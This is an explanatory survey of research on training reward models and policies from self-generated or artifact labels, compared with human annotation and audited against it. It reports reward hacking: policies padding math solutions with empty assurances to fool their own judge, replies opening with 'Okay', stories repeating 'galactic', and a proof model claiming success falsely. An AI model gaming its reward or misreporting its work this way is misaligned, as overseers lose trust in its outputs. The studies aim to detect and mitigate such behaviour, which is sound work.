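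With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to

π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

If the agent has only two possible responses, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that recomputes the score from the current policy in each round. At β = 1, each round of this version would square the odds, so the 60% response would reach 96% after three.

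Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough samples and a sufficiently flexible model, training converges on a policy that nearly always gives the starting model's most likely response. The number of samples needed depends on *coverage*, or how probable that response was under the starting model. In the worst case, methods that only sample from the starting model need roughly a thousand times as many samples when this probability is one in a thousand as when it is close to one. Exploration during training can reduce the number needed under further assumptions.

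These theorems don't prove that the most likely response is correct. The paper assumes this and supports it with experiments, in which picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. But the assumption can fail even when the model usually gets the answer right. Suppose the agent gives the right saving 60% of the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and a wrong saving 40% of the time, spread evenly over only ten. Each wrong response is then more probable than any right one, so sharpening at β = 1 lowers the share of right answers from 60% to 18%, whereas a majority vote on the saving would favour the right figure.

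### Can a model's own labels teach it anything?

There is a general argument against all labels of this kind:

1. The pipeline computes the labels from nothing but the model and its prompts.
2. Computation cannot add information about what people want.
3. Therefore the labels teach the model nothing new about what people want.

The first premise is true only of a closed pipeline. It fails if a test result, a retrieved document or a human ranking informs the judgement. The judge's prompt can also contain outside information. If a council officer adds "prefer reports under ten pages" to it, the resulting labels reflect the officer's stated preference.

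The second premise is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the council's preferences, M for the model and L for the labels. If the pipeline computes L from M and from prompts that don't depend on W, then

I(W; L) ≤ I(W; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. More samples or a longer chain of judgements can't get round this limit.

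The conclusion follows, but the labels can still be useful. The running costs of the two kinds of bus already determine the saving of £1.8 million, so in this sense the calculation adds no information, but the council still needs someone to do it. Huang and colleagues answer the objection in the same way, by treating self-improvement as a computational matter. The model contains knowledge that it does not reliably use when it writes, and training can make that knowledge easier to use.

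This reply works when pretraining has already settled what counts as good, as it has for arithmetic, but not when preferences vary between the people a system serves. Suppose two councils send identical requests, but one wants a firm recommendation and the other wants only a list of options. The pipeline produces the same labels for both. If those labels match the first council's preference in 80% of the pairs that differ on this point, they match the second's in 20%, so the average is 50% whatever the judge decides. Sharpening would turn the model's slight leaning into a firm habit without any evidence of what either council wants, which someone would have to get by asking them.

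### Models that reward themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made self-judgement popular, but its method began with human data. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers. A model wrote the judgements, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings of the answers.

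The model then trained with DPO on 3,964 pairs of its own best-scoring and worst-scoring answers, and the resulting model repeated the procedure with 6,942 new pairs. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before these two rounds to 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second.

The model improved on most kinds of request but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, which fits the sharpening account. They expect the effect to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

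### When the policy learns to exploit its own judgement

More recent experiments do show large gains in mathematics, at least for a while. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without using the reference answers as rewards. The model wrote a solution, then read it together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the model was trained on the reference answers.

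When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled with repetitions of the final figure and empty assurances that it was the only logical answer. The judge tended to score such text highly whether or not the answer was right. Freezing the judge at its starting point had made little difference to accuracy in shorter runs.

Adding other judges didn't prevent the collapse either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but the policy still found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Different judges can therefore share a weakness, even if their ordinary errors differ.

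A small number of true answers did help. For a fraction of the prompts, the researchers showed the judge the reference answer before asking the question. Accuracy stayed stable with answers on 10% of prompts and declined only slightly with answers on 1%, which would be about 75 of GSM8K's training problems.

One plausible reason that so few reference answers are enough is that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". Suppose empty assurances raise that probability from 95% to 99% on ordinary prompts, which adds 0.04 to the reward. On a prompt where the judge is given the reference answer, a wrong solution might cut the probability to 0.1% and lower the reward by 6.9. Even if only 1% of prompts have reference answers, the average reduction of 0.07 exceeds the gain. The policy's input doesn't show which prompts have them, so the policy can't limit its assurances to the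 others. Council reports have no reference answers, so a developer would need some human judgements in their place.

Self-judgement also rewarded logical reasoning, which comparison with reference answers did not. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave policies the true answer with each training problem but a random answer with each test problem. Policies trained on the final answer, or on a judgement of whether it was correct, learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A policy trained on a judgement of whether the reasoning led logically from the question to an answer solved over 80% of the problems despite the false answers.

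The method can involve a trade-off. In one experiment, models were trained either on reference answers alone or with an added self-judged reward for staying faithful to a supplied text. The added reward raised accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness from 61.8% to 70.4%, but lowered average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training from 62.1% to 57.0%.

### Training a reward model on its own verdicts

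The same approach can train the reward model instead of the policy. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use a reward model that compares two answers by writing a critique and then a verdict. For each pair it gives eight verdicts, scored +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The label is the sign of

average of the current verdicts + average of the past labels for this pair.

With A scored as +1 and B as −1, five of eight verdicts for report A give a current average of +0.25. If the past labels were A, B and B, their average is −0.33, which outweighs the current average, so the label stays B despite the new majority for A. When the two averages cancel, the pair gets no reward. Including past labels prevents a brief change of opinion from reversing the training, but it also preserves an error that the model makes from the start. Critiques that agree with the label and resemble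 the model's other critiques of the pair get a further small bonus.

The table gives average accuracy on five reward-model benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Existing preference labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Votes plus past labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Votes plus past labels, with critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method beat training on existing labels for both models, but only the self-trained version received the critique bonus. Without the bonus, the larger self-trained model did slightly worse than the same model trained on existing labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models' own labels were better, since the bonus might also have improved the version trained on existing labels.

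In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrain a reward model while it is training a policy. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. SAVE treats answers above this average as positive examples and those below it as negative, and trains the reward model to push the two groups further apart. Early in training, it ignores answers close to the average.

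SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. After correction for length, a policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original. SAVE started from a reward model already trained on preference pairs, so it supplements those labels rather than replacing them.

SAVE's labels can't directly correct a mistaken ranking, because they come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates long introductions and the policy learns to write them, SAVE marks those reports as positive examples and raises their scores further. Wang and colleagues argue that the policy exposes the reward model's weak points, which then become useful training data. But the loss on that data measures agreement with the reward model's own labels, so any correction has to come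 indirectly, from what the model learns on other prompts.

### Do models favour their own writing?

If models prefer their own text, a model judging its own outputs might reject valid corrections. Guey and Bougault review earlier evidence for this bias in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026). Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models recognise and favour their own text when judging quality, and that models better at recognising it favour it more. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that repeated self-revision amplifies the bias.

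Guey and Bougault tested revision using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, they found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, without seeing that conversation.

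Models rejected 15.3% of the good fixes to their own drafts, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the test found no reliable sign that models defend their own drafts. The test also can't separate the effect of authorship from differences in how strict the models are. The four models each rejected between 14% and 18% of fixes to their own drafts, but fresh models rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on which model had written the drafts.

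The test is consistent with the earlier findings because the tasks differ. The earlier studies found the bias in judgements of quality, and choosing the better bus report is such a judgement. Checking whether a text is in capital letters leaves little room for taste. The test also used mid-range models, because stronger ones make too few errors on these instructions.

The draft filter depends on authors both accepting good edits and rejecting harmful ones. In the experiment, authors accepted about 85% of good edits, but Guey and Bougault could not test whether they would reject harmful ones because none arose in the first pilot.

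A model's general preference for its own writing matters less when it compares two of its own drafts than when one of the drafts comes from a person or another model. When the model wrote both drafts, the larger risk is that it misses the same error in each.

### Limiting what the system may judge

A developer can use an external check for the most important decision and self-judgement for the rest. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair software. Tests determine whether an attempt passes or fails. If every attempt at a task fails, they all get a reward of 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task, even though some attempts found the right file and others made no progress.

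Behavioral Self-Rewarding has the current policy compare pairs of attempts that had the same test result. A Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores, which the method converts into a bonus or penalty. In the main experiments, it adjusts the rewards of failed attempts only, by at most 0.15 in either direction. Passing attempts keep their reward of 1, so self-judgement cannot give a failed attempt a higher reward than a passing one.

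Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified after 400 training steps with this method, compared with 32.1% when trained on test results alone. Qwen3-32B solved 35.5% after 270 steps with this method and 34.4% with test results alone, a difference smaller than the baseline's variation between evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gains, so the rankings themselves seem to have helped.

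Unlike the acting policy, the judge could read the reference patch, the known solution to the task. The labels therefore combine the policy's judgement with two external sources of information, the tests and the patch. The result is stronger evidence for using self-judgement to interpret a known solution than for using self-judgement alone.

### From expert scores to automatic labels

A mathematical proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so a judge must examine the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), human experts first scored proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. A model called the verifier then learned to predict these scores and explain the flaws.

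The verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if it made up the flaws. Experts therefore also scored a set of its explanations, and a second judge learned from those scores to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the explanations, as measured by that judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Only then did the researchers automate the labels for new proofs:

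1. The verifier examines each proof many times.
2. If an examination reports a flaw, further runs check the report, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score.
4. If no examination finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say it agreed well with expert judgements. It relies on the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If a single examination finds a certain flaw 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent examinations will find it 97% of the time. But a proof whose flaw the verifier never recognises will pass all 16 and enter the training data as correct.

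The proof-writing model started from the verifier's own parameters, yet it was a poor judge of its own work at first. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even when the separate verifier easily found errors. The researchers therefore made honest assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment).

A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect receives a reward of 0. If it correctly identifies the proof's faults instead, it can receive 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

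Human experts graded the final model's best competition proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These grades are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores, and they show that automatic labels can replace some human labels once experts have trained the verifier. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so the experts could teach the verifier a common standard. The two councils that want different kinds of report have no common standard for a verifier to learn.

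## How the labels compare with human annotation

Artifact labels and human labels are both imperfect measurements. People can disagree about which of two outputs is better, and they can all miss the same fault.

| | Artifact labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Where an output came from, or its score under a rule | One reader's choice |
| Typical errors | Whole groups of pairs labelled the wrong way round | Disagreement between readers, and faults that most readers miss |
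| Cost | Computing time, from almost nothing for draft order to many continuations for each reasoning step | Minutes of a reader's time for each pair, and more for expert work |
| When the policy changes | The pipeline can label new outputs at once, but the rule may no longer hold | Old labels cover old outputs, and new labels cost as much as the first ones |
| Checking | The rule is explicit, but checking its results takes people or reference answers | Several people can read the same pair, but they may share a blind spot |

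Direct comparisons have gone both ways. An assistant trained on ICM's labels scored about as well as one trained on human labels, whereas reward models trained on continuation labels were much worse at finding errors than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Three other experiments avoided human comparisons in training and then measured the result against models trained on human labels. They used the system's own outputs to different degrees:

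- A video experiment used generated videos and damaged versions of them. The generator that the researchers later trained supplied only the rejected videos in two of the eight kinds of pair.
- A web-text experiment used passages from web pages and none of the system's outputs.
- A judge experiment used answers from another model, but the judge wrote most of the verdicts it learned from.

Most of the benchmarks used to evaluate these models rely on human labels, so "without human labels" describes only the training. If a reward model was right where the annotators were wrong, a human-labeled benchmark would count its answer as an error.

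### Edited videos against human choices

Li, He and colleagues (2026) built the preference pairs for *IsoVRBench* by taking a generated video and changing one thing about it to make it worse. The original is always the preferred video. One edit cuts the video into six segments and shuffles them, which keeps every frame but puts events in the wrong order. Another repeats frames to make the motion stutter. Others generate the video again with one detail of the prompt changed or with fewer processing steps, and three replace it with a weaker generator's output for the same prompt.

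People compared 45 pairs of each kind and agreed with the label on 347 of 360, or 96%. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for videos rendered with fewer steps.

The researchers then trained a reward model on 160,000 edited pairs. They compared it with VideoReward, which has the same design and 2-billion-parameter starting model but was trained on a larger set of human preferences. They also made a third model by training VideoReward further on the edited pairs. The table shows how often each model matched the human choice.

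| Benchmark | Size | Edited pairs | Human labels | Human labels, then edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 69.0 |

The model trained only on edited pairs beat VideoReward on one benchmark and trailed it on three. The gap on MJ-Bench-Video is about six items, too few to mean much.

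A model can score well on these benchmarks by recognising which generator made each video, as well as by judging the video's quality. Li and colleagues built a predictor that was given the identities of the two generators behind each pair, but not the videos. It matched the human choice 77% of the time on VideoGen-RewardBench and 74% on GenAI-Bench, better than all three reward models. A generator's recognisable style is therefore a strong shortcut, and a reward model can learn it even from correct human labels.

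VideoReward seems to have learned to score videos partly by which generator made them. VBench-2.0 includes two generators that were missing from VideoReward's training data, and VideoReward underrated both. People preferred videos from Sora, one of the two, in 62% of comparisons, while VideoReward's scores implied 48%. It overrated the two generators that were in its training data. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. Five of the eight kinds of edited pair have the same generator on both sides, so a reward model can't learn this shortcut from them.

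Edited pairs can also cover faults that ordinary preference data rarely isolate. People always judged the shuffled videos to be worse, but VideoReward, the best of nine existing reward models, scored them lower only 61% of the time. The two models trained on edited pairs reached 85% and 90% on new prompts. Two independently made videos seldom differ only in the order of events, which probably explains why VideoReward learned so little about order from human labels.

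Li and colleagues trained a video generator against each reward model. People preferred the generator trained with the edited-pair model to the one trained with VideoReward in 56% of 240 judgements. These covered only 80 pairs of videos, each judged three times, so the standard error is at least 3.2 percentage points and the lead could be chance. On VBench-2.0, the first generator scored 49.8 and the second 49.0, but the first would have scored lower than the second if one of the 18 dimensions, consistency between camera views, were left out.

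### Web text as a source of labels

Preference pairs can be built without a model's outputs. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split each passage of mathematical web text into a beginning and a continuation. For each beginning, they label the real continuation as chosen and the continuations of all other passages in the batch as rejected, so a batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons.

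According to the density ratio, the best score measures how much more likely a continuation is after this beginning than after the others. How well a continuation must fit to score highly therefore depends on the alternatives. When the researchers cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, rose by at most 0.8 points. When they allowed cuts in mid-sentence, it rose by up to 7.7 points, and by 16.1 on the math section. They explain that the first method tended to batch together passages from unrelated pages, which are easy to tell apart, while the second often kept several passages from one page together. All these gains are the highest reached during training, and finding when the model reached them requires a labelled benchmark.

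Fan and colleagues also trained policies against their best reward model. The table shows the accuracy of two Llama models on mathematics problems. The Skywork column gives the better result from two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which learned from 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Policy and test | Before training | Untrained reward model | Web-text reward model | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
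| Llama 3B, MATH | 26.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 42.3 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

The untrained reward model, which contained the same language model but had learned nothing from the web text, still accounts for 13.1 of the 15.2 points that the smaller policy gained on MATH. The web-text labels added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Much of the improvement would have happened without these labels, as with the random labels in the caption experiment.

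### A judge trained on synthetic pairs

In an earlier and widely cited comparison, *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model without human preference labels to judge answers by writing out its reasoning and then a verdict. For each of about 20,000 requests from real users, they had a model write a good answer, then write a similar but different request and answer that one. The second answer may be well written, but it answers the wrong question, so the method labels it as rejected.

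The judge, Llama3-70B-Instruct, wrote up to 15 verdicts on each pair. The researchers kept one verdict per pair that matched the label, trained the judge on the verdicts they kept, and repeated the procedure with the improved judge. They also ran the procedure with HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations, in place of the synthetic pairs. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench, where the judge started at 75.4%.

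| Round | Synthetic pairs | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 88.3 | not reported |

In the paper's main comparison, a model trained for five rounds on synthetic pairs scored 88.3%, and one trained for a single round on human labels scored 85.6%. When the number of rounds was equal, training on human labels gave higher scores at first, and training on synthetic pairs gave slightly higher scores later. A conventional reward model, which gives a score without writing out its reasoning, reached 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2.

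After their last rounds of training, the judge trained on synthetic pairs was better on difficult conversations (84.2% against 77.2%), while the judge trained on human labels was better on reasoning (85.1% against 81.0%). On MT-Bench, which directly measures agreement with people, training on synthetic pairs raised accuracy only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. The synthetic pairs helped such a model apply what it had learned, so the experiment doesn't show that these pairs could have replaced the earlier human data.

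### How far people agree

The people who compared the trained video generators often disagreed. Li and colleagues collected three rounds of judgements on the same 240 comparisons, and pairs of rounds agreed on an average of 59.4% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18.

If each comparison has a right answer and each reader finds it independently with probability q, two readers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 59.4% when q is about 72%. A rule that was always right would then match a single reader's label only about 72% of the time, and a developer who measured that agreement might discard the rule.

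The disagreement does not look like random error, though. If readers with q = 72% erred independently on every comparison, they would contradict themselves about 20% of the time when comparing three videos, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened in only 5 of 240 cases, or 2%. Rankings were almost always consistent within a round but differed between rounds. If that reflects differences in taste, a majority vote will favor the more common taste, and adding readers won't remove the disagreement, so one of the two councils with different ideas of a good report would still be badly served.

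Agreement also depends heavily on the outputs. These videos came from three versions of the same generator. Almost everyone agreed with the label when one video was visibly damaged.

### Differences that readers miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why readers may split evenly between two outputs. The outputs may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a reader chooses the first output are

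η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the reader would see after careful study. The factor β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a pull towards one output for other reasons, such as a familiar layout. When β is close to 0 and there is no such pull, readers split about evenly however large Δ is. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for attention, so it treats an even split as a sign of equal value. More labels of the same kind can't correct this, because they only measure the whole sum more precisely.

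Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most readers are right about every pair. In a version of Xing's example, report A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. B and C have the same layout, so the difference between them is easy to see and 88% of readers prefer B. A's strength is a cost model that few readers check, so only 60% prefer A to B and only 60% prefer A to C. With equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most readers prefer A to B.

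This happens because no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. Xing looked for the same kind of misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistencies that no single score per model could explain made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The misfit is small and weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It could also arise from pooling different prompts and voters.

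Decision times may help to separate close comparisons from hard ones. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. The time taken gave some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice almost entirely lacked. Judging angles is much simpler than judging reports, so this would need testing in each annotation project, but recording the times takes almost no extra effort.

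An artifact label doesn't depend on a reader's attention. When a program plants an error in a cost model, the error is labeled even if most readers would miss it. This is an advantage of deliberate degradation for faults that are hard to see, provided that the planted errors resemble the policy's own.

### Reward hacking with human labels

A policy trained against human preferences can also learn to exploit what readers liked. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two tasks with no checkable answer, counselling and short-story writing. The counselling reward model was based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. On both tasks, the reward score kept rising over 200 training steps, while a separate measure of quality rose and then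 fell. The counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the writing benchmark score from 58.9 to 54.8.

The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The fault is repetition across many outputs, so comparing two outputs can't reveal it. A single reply that starts with "Okay" does no harm, and a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark it down.

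Order labels would not have revealed the habit of opening with "Okay" either. Once nearly every draft does this, the first and second drafts don't differ in it, so the label contains no information about it. An artifact pipeline can produce fresh pairs from the current policy at little cost, but they help only if the labeling rule can distinguish good from bad in the new outputs.

Baldo and colleagues kept the human-trained reward model and added penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent outputs with their scores and described any bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A smaller model then checked every new output against the list of habits, and each match lowered the reward by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, above the best scores reached without them. Retraining the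 reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent reward hacking, so the penalties still helped afterwards.

### How much of a preference can a rule state?

The penalties work because a person or model can put the fault into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of human preference can be put into words. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, they collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields. The judgements came from things people did anyway, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or approving a change to software.

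They used automatic methods to find criteria that predict these choices. Programs checked some criteria and a language model judged others, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. One predictor used only the results for the stated criteria, while the full model also learned from the texts.

The predictors are compared by AUC, the probability of ranking a preferred text above one that people did not prefer. Guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore achieved 57% of the full model's gain over guessing (0.165 of 0.292).

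Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more than whole fields did, and in some mathematics and coding tasks the criteria did not capture over a quarter of the predictable preference.

The preference that the stated criteria don't capture affects which output a developer would select. When the two predictors chose different papers as the most cited in a group, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other predictor. When they chose different answers to a mathematics question as the accepted one, the ratio was 1.4. Training a preference model to put more weight on the stated criteria also made it lose more of the preference they don't capture.

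Part of the full model's lead may come from features unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues removed as many as they could find, and they don't claim that what remains is knowledge people have but can't express. Upvotes and citations also reflect popularity, which a council choosing a report would not care about.

Among artifact labels, those made by deliberate degradation depend most on describing quality in words, since someone has to name a fault before a program can plant it. Labelling a later draft as better doesn't require anyone to describe what improved. If revision improves a report's argument in ways that nobody can explain, the reward model can still learn that improvement from the pairs, along with everything else that revision changes. A person comparing two reports can also respond to qualities they can't name, even if the system's own revisions don't improve those qualities.

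### Combining the two kinds of label

Many developers can afford some human labels but not enough. One use for them is as a seed. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) proceed in three steps:

1. They train a reward model on the labelled pairs.
2. The reward model labels the remaining pairs, and they keep each label to which it gives a probability of at least 80%.
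3. They train the reward model again on the seed and the kept labels, then return to the second step.

With human labels for one sixteenth of the data, about 44,000 pairs, Llama3-8B scored 68.8% on RewardBench. Three rounds of this procedure raised its score to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% when it trained on all the human labels. The model's own labels closed 88% of the gap, compared with 76% for the smaller Gemma-2B, which began with a quarter of the human labels.

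Some of these seed labels came from AI feedback, because the data mixture includes UltraFeedback. The results therefore show how much a small set of existing labels can achieve, regardless of whether they came from people or AI.

The procedure can also preserve flaws in the seed. On the difficult-conversation part of RewardBench, Gemma-2B scored 50.0% before any training, 36.0% after training on the seed and 35.7% after three rounds. Even training on all the labels gave only 37.5%. He et al. explain that this part of the test favours shorter answers, while the easier conversation part favours longer ones. A reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers will be confident about many of the pairs it gets wrong, so a confidence threshold does not filter out those labels.

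Skywork-Reward-V2 uses labels verified by people to guide the models that label the rest. This applies human judgement to far more pairs than anyone could read. Mistakes in the verified labels can also carry over to the rest, so carefully checking a verified label is worth more than checking an ordinary one.

Another design sends each pair to either a person or the automatic rule, depending on which is more likely to be right. Among 1,000 pairs from the earlier example, the rule "later is better" is right for 95% of the 900 rough reports and 30% of the 100 polished ones. Suppose a person is right for 90% of each.

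| Who labels the pairs | Human comparisons | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The rule labels all | 0 | 885 |
| A person labels all | 1,000 | 900 |
| A person labels 100 random pairs, the rule the rest | 100 | about 887 |
| A person labels the polished pairs, the rule the rest | 100 | 945 |

Routing by kind beats human labelling throughout and needs a tenth of the comparisons. Choosing the 100 pairs at random wastes most of the effort on reports that the rule already handles well. But to route by kind, the developer must know in advance that polished reports are the problem.

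Pooling the two kinds of label without such knowledge helps less. Wang and colleagues mixed synthetic pairs with the human-labeled HelpSteer2 data in five proportions and trained the judge for one round on each mixture. Accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 85.8%, compared with 85.6% for the human labels alone, and showed no consistent trend as the proportions changed.

### Auditing a labelling rule

To find out where a rule fails, a developer can have people compare a sample of the pairs it has labelled. Suppose readers check 400 random pairs and agree with the rule on 300. The estimated label agreement is 75%, with a standard error of

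√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.022,

or 2.2 points, so the true figure probably lies between 71% and 79%.

That is precise enough for the average, but a group of reversed labels can go unnoticed in an average, as with the polished reports. If one pair in ten is polished, the sample contains about 40 such pairs.

A moderate failure is easy to miss in a group of 40 pairs, even if someone looks at the group separately. At 75% agreement, the standard error for a group this size is 6.8 points, three times as large as for the whole sample. If the true agreement were 45%, the reward model would learn the wrong preference, but the standard error would be 7.9 points, so the readers could find 55% or 60% agreement and accept the group. Reducing the standard error from 7.9 to 2.5 points would take about 400 pairs from this group alone.

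Searching many groups also creates false alarms. If a developer splits the 400 pairs into ten groups of 40 and the rule is right 75% of the time in all of them, there is a 23% chance that its measured accuracy will be 60% or less in at least one group. It is safer to use the first sample to find suspicious groups and then check them with new pairs drawn from the same groups.

The readers' errors also affect the result. If readers are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent of the rule's, a rule that is right on a fraction a of the pairs will agree with them on a fraction 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). An observed agreement of 75% then means the rule is right on about 81% of the pairs. But if readers and rule both favour longer reports, they will agree on pairs where both are wrong, and the audit will overestimate the rule's accuracy. Giving readers more time, or using readers who have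 checked the cost model, would reduce that risk more than collecting a larger sample of quick judgements.

An audit of 400 pairs takes 200 hours if three readers each spend 10 minutes on every pair. At the same pace, Lv and colleagues' readers would need 2,500 hours for their 5,000 queries. But the developer has to repeat the audit whenever further training changes the policy's outputs.
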